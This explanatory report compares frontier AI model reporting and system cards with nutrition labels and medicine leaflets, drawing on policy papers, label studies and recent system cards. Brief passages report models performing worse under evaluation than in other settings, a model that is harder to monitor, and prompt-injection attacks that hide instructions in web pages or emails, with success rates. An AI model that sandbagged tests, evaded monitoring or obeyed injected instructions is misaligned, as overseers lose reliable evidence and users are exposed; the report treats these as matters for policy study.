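# Model reporting and tiered information sharing by frontier AI developers, and the comparison with food and medicine labels

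## What developers know about their models, and who needs to know it

Model reporting means that a company that builds an AI model records what the model can do, how the company trained and tested it, and what could go wrong in its use, and shares some of that record with outsiders. It matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. They know far more about their models than the governments, researchers, businesses and individuals who have to deal with the consequences, but some of what they know would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish in full. One way to handle this is tiered disclosure, in which the developer gives different audiences different amounts of detail about the same model or risk. For example, a government might get the complete results of a test on biological weapons while the public gets a short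 summary.

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) sets out an early plan for model reporting and tiered information sharing, and compares this reporting to the documents that come with medicines and food. Since then, developers have published many reports on their models, and several jurisdictions have made some reporting compulsory.

A system card is the long report that a frontier developer publishes when it releases a model. It covers the model, its safeguards and its safety tests, and it grew out of the model card, a shorter format that researchers proposed in 2019. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for, which results trigger action and what it then does. In the early frameworks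 that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers, companies typically plan to run evaluations during training, before deployment and after it, and they name conditions under which they would halt work. But only three of the twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) commit the company to ongoing public disclosure of its risk assessments.

### The information gap

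According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI and its risks, developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose and how the model performed in their own tests. They don't share much of this outside the company. Developers have legitimate reasons for withholding details of training data, such as protecting intellectual property and keeping the model secure, but doing so can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. It also makes safety harder to assess. Researchers have shown that filtering training data can keep a model from learning about biological threats, so an auditor who does not know what a developer filtered out is missing part of the explanation for the model's behaviour.

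Outsiders can't easily find these things out. They can question a released model, but they can't repeat its training to check a claim about it. A state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that this cost has grown by a factor of roughly 3.5 a year since 2020, a rate that would take the largest training runs past a billion dollars by 2027. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public, and outsiders can hardly ask about a model whose existence is secret. For these systems, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests a mix of high-level public statements, redacted reports and secure audits.

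Developers do not fully understand their own models, so even full disclosure would leave much unexplained. Researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. Models can do well on multiple-choice tests by taking shortcuts, and in experiments some have performed worse under evaluation than in other settings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of language models fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions, so publishing the scores would not have revealed the problem.

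Developers do not always know the most about their models. A single model may be used in healthcare, finance and education products at once, and developers find it hard to track everything people do with it. Deployers, the businesses and public bodies that build on a model or use it, have some of the knowledge that developers lack. They see failures in their own settings that no test before release would have caught.

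This leaves policymakers with what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, their rules may be ineffective or harmful, but if they wait for firm evidence, the damage may come first. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as an attempt to ease the dilemma by generating more evidence. The law lets companies design their own risk management, because they hold much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. It also gives public bodies powers to check the companies' claims. The arrangement is awkward because the regulator learns about the risk largely from the firm it regulates.

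### Different readers, different decisions

A regulator has to decide whether to step in. It may want further tests, advice from specialists in biology or national security, or a change in the threshold at which the rules apply. To make these decisions, it needs evidence detailed enough to let it disagree with the developer, so a statement that a model passed is insufficient.

A rival developer has the narrower problem of working out whether its own models share a weakness that someone else has found. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) lists possible responses, such as revising the developer's safety framework or changing its emergency plans, internal audits and customer screening. The developer can make most of these changes without seeing another company's training data.

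An outside evaluator needs access to the model, ideally including a version without safeguards, and enough information about earlier tests to do more than repeat them. A hospital choosing a model for its clinics needs to know where the model fails in work like the hospital's. A member of the public may only want to know whether to believe an answer about a medicine, or what will happen to a private letter pasted into a chat window.

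No single document serves all these people. The details that let a regulator check how a model was tested for bioweapons risk could also help someone who wants such a weapon, and a summary that is safe to publish would leave out what the regulator needs. Length is also a problem, since a patient will not read two hundred pages to find one warning. People broadly accept that one document is not enough, but AI Singapore (2026), which brought regulators, practitioners and academics together to discuss the question, judged that the field was still in the early stages of working out what information to provide, to whom, when and why.

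### The UK scheme of October 2023

The UK government published its paper on 27 October 2023, a few days before hosting an international summit on AI safety. It had asked frontier developers to publish their safety policies before the summit, and the paper was a companion for readers of those policies. The paper lists nine kinds of practice, some already in use and others still under discussion among researchers and civil society. Reporting is the third. The list had no legal force. The government called it a "potential menu" and said that it was not mandating any combination of the items.

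The scheme separates model-agnostic from model-specific information. Model-agnostic information describes how a company manages risk regardless of the model. It includes the company's risk assessment methods, its internal governance, and its record of security and safety incidents, including near misses. The government suggested that companies might update their account of governance about once a year. Model-specific information covers a single model's training data, the computing power behind it, its test results, and the developer's measures to reduce its risks. An overseer needs both kinds, because a company can apply an excellent procedure badly to a particular model, and reassuring test results mean less if nobody knows what the company would have done with worrying ones.

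The developer would then report information about each model at three points. Before training, it would describe the planned model and its data to the relevant government authorities and state the maximum computing power it intended to use, where that power was located and who supplied it. It would also predict the model's dangerous capabilities and argue, partly from experiments with smaller models, that the training run did not carry unacceptable risk. During training, it would report at each evaluation checkpoint any dangerous capabilities that had emerged and whether it had expected them, so the authorities could compare its predictions with the results. These updates would also cover changes in the outside world, such as the release of another AI tool that the model could work with.

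The fullest account comes at deployment. It could cover the model's capabilities and risks before and after safety measures, and the results of internal and external evaluations. It could also include how much time and money went into the evaluations, how independent the evaluators were, and what access they had. The authorities could receive all of this, while the public would get part of it in a published report such as a model card, without anything that was commercially sensitive or would expose vulnerabilities or spread dangerous capabilities.

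The table gives the UK government's proposal for each recipient.

| Recipient | Information | Level of detail | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government authorities, including regulators and security agencies | Risk management and governance; incidents and near misses; model details at all three moments | Complete, under robust security; some items directly to security agencies | Oversight of high-risk development |
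| Other frontier developers | Lessons from risk assessments and evaluations; some details of incidents | Limited, and easier to share when model-agnostic | Learning and better practice |
| Independent third parties | Whatever helps an evaluation or technical audit | Specific, case by case; sometimes much of what governments get | Evaluation and audit |
| Downstream users, including deployers | For example, uses that break the developer's terms | Specific, through user terms or published information | Reducing risk along the supply chain; consumer confidence |
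| The public | Overviews of the model's purpose and uses; summaries of risk assessments, test results and incidents | General, without sensitive details | Public scrutiny and confidence |

The authorities could also collect commercially sensitive material from several companies and share it with industry in aggregated or anonymised form.

This scheme serves deployers worst. The paper defines a user as any person or organisation that uses a frontier system, so a hospital and its patients fall into the same row, and the only example of what they might receive is a list of uses that break the terms of service. That list would do little to help the hospital evaluate a model. Yet elsewhere in the paper, the UK government wanted developers to require deployers to run their own evaluations, suited to the setting in which they use a model, and recognised that deployers would need information and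 data to do so.

In 2023, some of the institutions in the top row, which were supposed to receive complete information, did not exist. The government acknowledged that the appropriate national and international bodies were still under consideration and that this limited what companies could share. These institutions also need staff who can understand the information, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some public institutions struggle to build the technical capacity to engage with AI research.

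The UK government made the comparison with consumer goods in one sentence of its paper, giving "information leaflets for medications and nutritional information on food packaging" as familiar examples of standardised documentation. It offered no evidence on how well these leaflets and labels work, and it didn't say which of their features a developer should copy. The comparison best fits the bottom row of the table, because a food label gives everyone the same figures, while most of the UK scheme is about people who receive something other than the public version.

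### Starting from the reader's decision

The UK scheme starts with the information developers hold and then determines how much of it each recipient should see. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that a company should first establish who will read a report and what that reader has to decide. Both spent decades on sustainability reporting, in which companies account for their effects on matters such as climate and human rights. Investors decide where to invest, while governments make and enforce policy. Civil society groups want to know how a company affects people so that they can campaign on those people's behalf. Some of these readers care about the model, others about the wider system around it, and others about the corporation, so one report will not satisfy them all.

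Allison-Hope and Wallace think developers should use materiality, a standard from financial reporting, to decide what to include in a report. Information is material if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's primary users, so the same fact can belong in one report but not in another. Benchmark scores may help a researcher or a customer, but the two doubt that the scores mean much to investors or policymakers, for whom it is more useful to know where the real risks are concentrated and who in management and on the board is responsible for them. Allison-Hope and Wallace also want reports to follow standard formats and a regular schedule, so that readers can compare companies with each other and across years. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has drafted disclosure recommendations of this kind, and Allison-Hope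 counts it among his clients, so neither is neutral.

The point about audiences seems right. Materiality is harder to carry over because someone has to judge what is material, and in practice that will be the developer. A regulator cannot object when a developer omits a test result the regulator doesn't know about. The remark about benchmarks is too broad if it covers dangerous-capability evaluations, because an official deciding whether a model needs tighter security may need those results and the methods behind them.

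Some evidence suggests that the information people want about a model depends more on the decision they face than on their profession. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 people who work on AI policy. Respondents chose the three most useful kinds of information for a low-stakes task, then for a higher-stakes task suited to their role. When the task became a health question, the share of end-users who chose information about the limits on a system's proper use rose from 12% to 44%. The builders' second task was to choose between models, and the share who picked at least one item about governance, such as independent audits or training data, rose from 56% to 77%. The policymakers' second task was still to judge a chatbot's answer, and their choices did not shift toward governance,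 which suggests that officials may want much the same information as other users when they read a chatbot's answer. These results are only suggestive, because the sample was not representative, the policy group was small and each group saw a different second scenario.

In the survey, only 29% of end-users knew of system cards or had used them, compared with 73% of builders and 68% of policymakers. Only 28% of end-users said that current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with about half of each of the other groups. Smith and colleagues want the same information to reach people in other forms as well, without developers publishing less. But one of the things end-users missed most was an indication of how confident the system is in a particular answer. A shorter or plainer system card would not provide this, because it describes the model as a whole rather than individual answers.

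## How food and medicine labels work, and what they change

The UK government's two examples, food labels and medicine leaflets, work differently. A food label stands alone, and in most countries no regulator approves its figures in advance. A medicine leaflet is the shortest of several documents about the same evidence, each written for a different audience. A regulator approves the leaflet's wording before the medicine goes on sale.

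### The food label

The United States has had a standard nutrition panel since 1973, but at first companies had to print it only on foods whose nutrients or health benefits they promoted. In 1990 Congress told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and most food, to design one label for packaged food. The resulting rule, FDA's *Food Labeling* (1993), required the label on most foods the agency regulates and set its format and list of nutrients.

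The required list of nutrients stops companies from printing only their best numbers. A cereal maker has to print the sugar as well as the fibre. The food rules in the eCFR, a continuously updated online copy of US federal regulations, also set a minimum letter height of one-sixteenth of an inch and require companies to list ingredients in descending order of weight.

All the amounts are per serving. The FDA sets serving sizes from what people customarily eat, so a company can't halve the calories on its label by halving the serving. eCFR's *Nutrition label content*, the parallel rule for meat, also ties every quantity to a defined serving. The label also gives many of the amounts as percentages of a reference daily intake, since few shoppers know whether 400 milligrams of sodium is a lot.

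The FDA lets companies choose how to work out the figures on their labels, but it specifies how those figures are checked. The agency takes one unit from each of 12 randomly chosen shipping cases, combines them and analyses the mixture, so that one unusual packet doesn't determine the result. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency (CFIA) tests three mixtures of four units each. It also leaves the method to the company and holds the company responsible for the label's accuracy.

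Even a food label with a dozen numbers needs a good deal of technical law. Food varies from batch to batch, so the US rules tolerate some error. A nutrient that occurs naturally in a food, such as fibre or a vitamin, must reach at least 80% of the declared amount, while calories, sugars, fat and sodium must not exceed 120% of it. OFW Law's *Declaring Small Amounts of Nutrients and Dietary Ingredients on Nutrition Labels* gives an example in which the upper limit conflicts with the rounding rules. A food with 0.70 grams of saturated fat per serving rounds to 0.5 grams on the label, but 0.70 is 40% more than 0.5, so a company that rounds correctly breaks the limit.

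Under federal law, a food is misbranded if its labelling is "false or misleading in any particular" (OpenJurist, *21 USC 343*). Companies may not ship misbranded food between states. The government can seize it, and prosecutors can bring a misdemeanour charge without showing that anyone meant to deceive.

### The layers of medicine information

A company that wants to sell a new medicine across the European Union files a dossier with the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Its five parts cover administrative material, summaries, manufacturing quality, laboratory and animal studies, and clinical trials. National experts review the dossier for the agency's scientific committee, which sends the company questions and can pause the review timetable until the answers arrive. The committee then recommends approval or refusal to the European Commission, which decides. Other readers get shorter documents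 about the same evidence.

| Document | Main readers | Contents | Who controls the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dossier | The regulator | Full trial reports, laboratory data, manufacturing details | The company writes it in a fixed format, and the regulator can demand more |
| Public assessment report | Researchers, health professionals, interested members of the public | The regulator's reasoning about benefits and risks, without commercially confidential material | The regulator |
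| Prescribing information | Doctors and pharmacists | Approved uses, doses, interactions, side effects, and who should not take the medicine | The company drafts it, and the regulator approves it |
| Package leaflet | Patients | How to take the medicine, what side effects to expect and when to get help | The company drafts it and tests it on readers, and the regulator approves it |

The public assessment report gives outsiders an account of the evidence written by someone other than the seller. EMA publishes one even when it refuses a medicine. Since 2016 it has also published redacted clinical reports for some medicines, though it suspended most of this work between 2018 and 2023.

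The prescribing information has fixed headings and terms. A "common" side effect affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 patients, and a "rare" one affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Doctors can learn these definitions, but most patients don't know them. *Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients* (Berry, Knapp and Raynor, 2002) found that members of the public took "common" to mean a far higher risk than the official one.

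EU law requires companies to consult patients about the leaflet. Under the European Commission's 2009 guideline on readability, a typical test has 20 participants, who look for answers in the leaflet and explain them in their own words. For each question, at least 16 of the 20 should find the answer and understand it. This catches confusing wording but doesn't test whether patients at home will read the leaflet, because participants are asked to read it.

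The regulator can change the company's draft before approving it, and the leaflet has to agree with the prescribing information. Both texts then become part of the medicine's licence, so the company needs permission to change them. But until 2007 the FDA could not order a company to change the safety warnings on a medicine already on sale. It spent more than a year negotiating with Merck over a heart-risk warning for the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in 2004.

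A trial with a few thousand patients will probably miss a side effect that affects one person in 50,000. So doctors, pharmacists and patients report suspected reactions after a medicine goes on sale, and companies must pass serious cases to the authorities within 15 days. One report does not prove that the medicine caused the problem. EMA and national regulators look for patterns across many reports, and EMA's safety committee weighs them against trials and other studies. If the committee thinks the medicine is a plausible cause, it can recommend a new warning, which the company has to add to the prescribing information and the leaflet. It can also recommend restricting the medicine or taking it off the market.

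### What people eat and what manufacturers put in the food

A label can change what people choose, or it can lead companies to change the product. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) measured these two effects separately. It pooled 60 studies from 11 countries that compared food with and without labels, from nutrient tables on packets to calorie counts on menus.

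Labels reduced consumers' calorie intake by 6.6% (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 8.8%) and their fat intake by 10.6%. People also ate 13.5% more vegetables, though this figure comes from only five results. Labels had no significant effect on how much saturated fat, fruit or whole grain people ate, according to *Front and center* (2018), a press release from Tufts University, which led the research.

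Manufacturers reduced the trans fat in their products by 64.3% and the sodium by 8.9%. The trans fat figure comes from three results and the sodium figure from four, and the confidence interval for trans fat runs from 37.5% to 91.1%, so the direction of the change is much clearer than its size. The researchers found no significant change in calories, saturated fat or fibre, but few studies had looked at these. Dariush Mozaffarian, the senior author, noted in the Tufts University release that trans fat and sodium are both additives, which companies may find easier to change than substances that occur naturally in food.

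The consumer figures are probably too high. Many of the 60 studies did not assign labels at random, and the restaurant studies often looked at a single meal. Cochrane's *Can calorie (energy) labelling change people's selection and consumption of food*, a 2025 review of calorie labels alone, pooled 16 randomised studies with 9,850 participants. Labels reduced the calories people selected by 1.8%, or about 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal, and the reviewers have high confidence in this result. People also ate 5.9% fewer calories, but the reviewers are less confident in this result because most of the eight studies behind it were short and took place in laboratories. An individual diner would not notice the smaller effect, but Cochrane suggests it could matter across a whole population.

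Reviewers disagree about whether the design of a label matters. Shangguan and colleagues found no consistent difference between types of label. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes*, a later review with more studies, found that warnings about particular nutrients multiplied the odds of choosing a healthier product by 3.6, compared with 1.5 for traffic-light colours. Its literature search ended in May 2021, seven years after Shangguan's, so it could include more research on warnings.

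### Chile's warning labels

Chile has the best-known warning labels. Since 2016, a packaged food with added sugar, sodium or saturated fat has had to carry a black octagon on the front, with words such as "high in sugar", for each legal limit it exceeds. The limits apply per 100 grams or 100 millilitres, and the government tightened them in 2018 and 2019. The same law bans the sale of products that carry a warning in schools and restricts their advertising.

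Taillie, Bercholz and colleagues (2024), in *Decreases in purchases of energy, sodium, sugar, and saturated fat*, compared the monthly purchases of 2,844 Chilean households from 2013 to 2019 with a projection of the trend from before the law. In the law's second phase, households bought 36.8% less sugar and 23.0% fewer calories in products above the limits than projected. They partly made up for this with other products, so the drop in their total purchases relative to the projection was smaller, at 20.2% for sugar and 8.3% for calories. Richer and poorer households cut their total calories by similar amounts.

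These are large effects for a label, but the label may not have caused all of them. The advertising and school rules took effect at the same time, and in 2018 the government banned all daytime television advertising of these products. The law applied to the whole country at once, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. Their results also depend on how many months of earlier purchases the projection uses. When Taillie and colleagues used 18 months instead of 36, the drop in calories from food was no longer significant, though a smaller drop in calories from drinks remained.

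Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Food Labeling Policies*, separated shoppers' choices from changes to the products. They followed about 524,000 regular customers of Walmart in Chile and calculated the sugar and calories in their shopping twice, once with up-to-date nutrient values and once with the values from 2016. The second calculation keeps recipes fixed, so any fall in it comes from shoppers choosing differently. The gap between the two comes from manufacturers changing the food. Shoppers and manufacturers both contributed to a 9% fall in sugar per dollar spent, from 27.3 to 24.9 grams, and a 6% fall in calories.

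Shoppers switched to different cereals rather than to other foods such as eggs. Sales of labelled cereals fell by 26% relative to unlabelled ones, but the difference for soft drinks was only about 10%. (These figures overstate the fall in labelled products, because they also count the rise in unlabelled ones.) Barahona's team thinks the labels had less effect on soft drinks because shoppers already knew which ones were sugary. In a survey of 1,500 people in Argentina, which had no such labels at the time, estimates of the sugar in soft drinks had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amounts, compared with 0.23 for calories in cereal. *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, an earlier paper by three of the same economists (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023), likewise found that most of the switching was away from products that people had wrongly believed to be healthy.

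Manufacturers reformulated products where it was easy to do so. They changed practically all the yogurts that had been above the limit, but only 5% of the cookies. A sweetener can replace sugar in yogurt, but sugar gives cookies bulk, and without it they may crumble. Many reformulated products ended up just under the legal limit, since the label gives companies no further reward for going lower. Chile requires no warning about sweeteners, and Taillie and colleagues also report that purchases of artificial sweeteners in drinks rose after the first phase.

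Under a single set of limits, the octagons often cannot help shoppers choose between products in the same category. In the Walmart data, 59% of spending was in categories where nearly all products had labels or almost none did. All these studies measure purchases, and Tufts University reported that too few of the studies in the 2019 review had measured obesity or other health risks to draw any conclusion about health.

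### Drug warnings and prescribing

Warnings about medicines mostly go to doctors, who decide what to prescribe and have the training to use the warnings, but the effects are still uneven. *Impact of FDA Drug Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina et al., 2012) reviewed 49 studies of US warnings about 16 medicines or groups of medicines. Some warnings had a strong and immediate effect, while many had a delayed effect or none. When the FDA advised closer monitoring of patients, doctors tended to prescribe less of the drug, but monitoring increased only modestly and briefly. Warnings about one group of patients often reduced prescribing to other groups too.

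Antidepressants show how a warning can go wrong. In 2003 and 2004 the FDA warned that the drugs might increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young people. In the trials it had reviewed, about 4% of young patients on the drugs had such thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on a placebo. The agency wanted doctors to watch these patients closely but did not tell them to stop prescribing. *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 11 US health plans covering about 1.1 million adolescents, 1.4 million young adults and 5 million older adults. In the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was below the earlier trend by 31.0% among adolescents, 24.3% among young adults and 14.5% among older adults, whom the warnings did not cover.

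Poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose over the same period by 21.7% among adolescents and 33.7% among young adults. Lu's team treated these poisonings as a sign of suicide attempts and suggested that the warnings had left some depressed people without treatment. Critics objected that this is a poor measure of suicide attempts. The number of deaths by suicide did not change. The fall in prescribing is much better established than the harm. The study can't separate the effects of the official warnings from those of the heavy news coverage, which gave patients and parents a simpler and more frightening version than the FDA's.

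### Whether mandatory disclosure works

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that governments should mostly stop requiring businesses and professionals to give ordinary people information for unfamiliar decisions, such as taking out a mortgage or consenting to surgery. For such a requirement to work, legislators have to pick the right information, the business or professional has to present it properly, and people have to notice it, read it, understand it and use it well. They argue that these steps rarely all succeed. People also face so many disclosures that they couldn't read them all even if each one were short.

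In their view, writing more simply does not solve the problem, because the decisions are complicated and a short summary has to leave out things that matter. They add that many people would rather take advice than master the subject. Legislators keep passing disclosure laws anyway, because they cost the government little and few people oppose them.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil had given a more hopeful account in *Full Disclosure* (2007), a comparison of disclosure policies in several fields. They found that disclosure works when it becomes part of the routines of both the people who receive the information and the companies that provide it. One of their main examples is Los Angeles County, where restaurants post a letter grade for hygiene by the door. For such a grade to work, diners have to see it when choosing a restaurant and be able to use it without effort, and the restaurant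 has to notice that it is losing customers and know how to win them back.

The evidence for that example has since weakened. Early research credited the Los Angeles grades with cutting hospital admissions for food-borne illness by about 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the data and traced the apparent improvement to a salmonella outbreak in southern California before the grades were introduced. When the outbreak ended, illness also fell in places without grades. A well-designed disclosure can therefore reach people at the right moment and still fail to change the outcome the government cares about.

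The food studies support parts of both arguments. Calorie labels change the average diner's choice very little, as Ben-Shahar and Schneider would expect. But their chain of steps omits companies that change their products because some customers might look at the label. In Chile, even a shopper who has never noticed the octagonal warnings buys yogurt with less sugar in it. Fung, Graham and Weil explain this better, although their condition that companies must be able to respond is hard to meet, as the cookies show. Neither book's argument about ordinary users applies to a medicine dossier, because the regulator employs specialists to read it and can refuse the licence if the evidence is poor.

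### The charge that labels forestalled stronger rules

In TIME in 2024, when some policymakers were proposing similar labels for AI, the historian Xaq Frohlich objected that disclosure can replace tougher regulation, because it lets a government respond to a problem without restricting what companies sell. In his account, the voluntary panel of 1973 cleared the way for companies to advertise dubious health benefits. By 1989 Louis Sullivan, the US health secretary, complained that shoppers had to be "linguists, scientists, and mind readers" to understand many labels. The mandatory label of the 1990s was much clearer, but obesity and other diet-related diseases kept rising. Frohlich thinks the label treated diet as a matter of individual choice, when many people couldn't afford healthy food or had no shop that sold it. He believes its greatest effect may have been to make companies reformulate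 their products, though they often replaced one unhealthy ingredient with another.

The rise in obesity doesn't show that the label blocked stronger measures. To show that, a historian would have to find a measure that was likely to pass and failed because the label existed, and Frohlich's article does not identify one. For trans fat, a stronger measure did follow the label. The FDA required companies to list trans fat from 2006, and in 2015 it ruled that partially hydrogenated oils, the main artificial source, were no longer generally recognised as safe, with most uses ending by 2018. The nine-year gap is consistent with the label delaying a ban, but also with it making a ban easier by pushing companies to find substitutes.

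Chile combined disclosure with restriction. It used the same nutrient limits to decide which products needed an octagonal warning label, which ones schools could not sell and which ones companies could not advertise to children.

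## From model cards to system cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues had product labels partly in mind when they designed the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed that anyone releasing a trained AI model should publish a one- or two-page record with it. Most of the team worked at Google, and they presented the paper at a conference in January 2019. At the time, an organisation choosing a face detector or a hiring tool had no reliable way to learn where it failed, and faults tended to come out only after they had affected someone. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

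### The card of 2019

The proposed card has nine parts, which developers can adapt to their models.

| Part | What the developer records |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model and when, its version and type, its licence, and where to send questions |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses outside the model's scope |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may change how well the model works |
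| Metrics | The measures of performance, the reasons for choosing them, and any cut-off for a decision |
| Evaluation data | The test datasets, the reasons for choosing them, and how the developer prepared them |
| Training data | The same details where possible, or at least how the data divide among the relevant groups |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor alone and for factors in combination |
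| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, and steps to reduce them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Groups missing from the tests, further tests to run, and other advice |

The entry for uses outside the model's scope was inspired by warning labels on food and toys. A developer might write that a model is for black-and-white images only.

Two related proposals from the same period covered other parts of an AI product. Datasheets for datasets record what a dataset contains, how its makers collected and processed it, and what it is for. FactSheets, proposed by IBM researchers, are declarations by the supplier of an AI service about the performance and safety of the whole service.

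Mitchell and colleagues wanted separate results for each group of people and each condition, because an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose a model misclassifies 14% of photos of older men and 4% of all other photos. If a tenth of the test photos show older men, the overall error rate is 5%, and a buyer who sees only that figure will not know about the problem. An average can also hide failures caused by poor lighting or an unusual camera. Medicine provided a precedent, as the FDA has required companies since 1998 to break down trial results by age, race and gender.

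Separate figures for women and for Black people can miss a problem that affects Black women. Mitchell and colleagues cite a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that a company with many women in secretarial jobs and many Black people in its factories could not be discriminating against Black women. But the women it hired as secretaries were all white, and the Black people it hired for its factories were all men.

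One of the paper's two sample cards covers a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. It reports four error rates for men and women of different ages. The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the model labels as smiling, and the false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it misses. The false discovery rate is the share of faces it labels as smiling that are not, so a rate of 0.14 means that 14 of every 100 detected smiles are mistakes. The false omission rate is the share of faces it labels as unsmiling that are smiling. The researchers chose a cut-off at which all four rates were between 0.04 and 0.14. The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for any other group, and the model missed a larger share of men's smiles than of women's.

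The developer of an app that picks out cheerful holiday photos could accept these errors. Mitchell's team ruled out using the model to detect emotions because the people who labelled the photos had judged only how faces looked. The photos also had no labels for skin type, so the results could not show whether the failures Buolamwini had found would recur.

The other sample card compares two versions of a model that scores online comments for toxicity. The first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better. A card written for the first version would therefore have misled anyone using the fifth.

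Unlike the FDA's food labels, model cards had no inspectors to check them. Mitchell and colleagues recognised that a card's accuracy depended on the integrity of whoever wrote it, and they doubted that standards could soon become strict enough to prevent misleading results. They also recommended outside audits. Model cards still spread, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 of them and found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. Most people who download models build things with them, and *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) repeats a concern that the cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's output.

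### Why the form changed

The 2019 card works best when the developer knows what the model is for. The makers of the smile detector could choose which error rates and age groups to report because they had photo applications in mind. People use a general-purpose model to write software, ask about symptoms and run office programs, so a statement of intended use rules out very little, and nobody can list every group and condition that matters. Developers now test a selection of uses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports separate tests for conversations with teenagers, questions from clinicians, unauthorised purchases and laboratory work.

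Developers also control much of a model's behaviour with separate programs that block dangerous requests, limit who gets access and monitor what the model does. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products. According to their *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that prevent it from performing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with a different level of safeguards. A card about the model alone would describe the two products identically, although they carry different risks. The old name still appears sometimes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a note that the company had changed "model card" to "system card" on page 13.

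Tests for severe misuse changed the documents most, because companies began to use the results to decide how to release a model. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) traces this change through eight documents from four companies. In its 2023 GPT-4 card, OpenAI mainly described examples of harmful behaviour and its efforts to prevent such behaviour, which it admitted were limited and sometimes brittle. A year later, it rated GPT-4o in each category of severe risk and rated the model medium overall, because its highest category, persuasion, was medium. In its 124-page Claude 4 card, Anthropic reported that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it released the model with the stronger protections that the threshold requires.

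Samadi concludes that a system card now works as a public argument for releasing a model. In the better cards, an outsider can follow the argument from a test result to a threshold, then to a safeguard and the remaining risk. Meta made this possible for its Muse Spark model by reporting the risk before and after safeguards. Google split its argument for Gemini 3 Pro across three documents, which works for someone who reads all three, but the short model card can easily circulate alone. Samadi read a few documents closely and measured nothing, but whether the argument holds together is a good question to ask about any card.

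### OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published the card on 3 September 2026, the day it released the model. The card compares Astra throughout with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It opens with a seven-point summary, which the company also put on its website as a separate page, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Most of the points describe improvements, but one is that OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor.

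**Training and internal use.** OpenAI describes the training data in one sentence, which says the datasets are diverse and were filtered, partly to reduce personal information. It does not break the data down by group, which was the minimum in the 2019 design. The part on internal deployment is more detailed. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, requires safeguards for a model this capable even inside the company. OpenAI reports that it encrypts copies of the model, monitors every use of the model with tools, and alerts staff who can stop a task. The model also had to pass alignment tests before employees could use it. These controls support the decision to let staff work with Astra, but the evidence for them is OpenAI's own description, and the part on internal deployment mentions no outside check.

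Several parts of the system card deal with harmful requests, young users, health advice, factual errors and attempts to trick the model. They support the decision to offer Astra to the general public. OpenAI built many of the tests from real conversations that its earlier models had handled badly, so the scores can show whether Astra has improved on GPT-5.6 Sol but, as OpenAI points out, not how often it goes wrong in ordinary use.

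One of these parts includes an outside test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for an AI agent in a web page or email. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks, up from 96.23% for the earlier model. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, used 1,810 selected attacks and allowed 15 attempts in each scenario. It estimated that at least one attempt would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results favour Astra, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's figure would underestimate what a persistent attacker can do.

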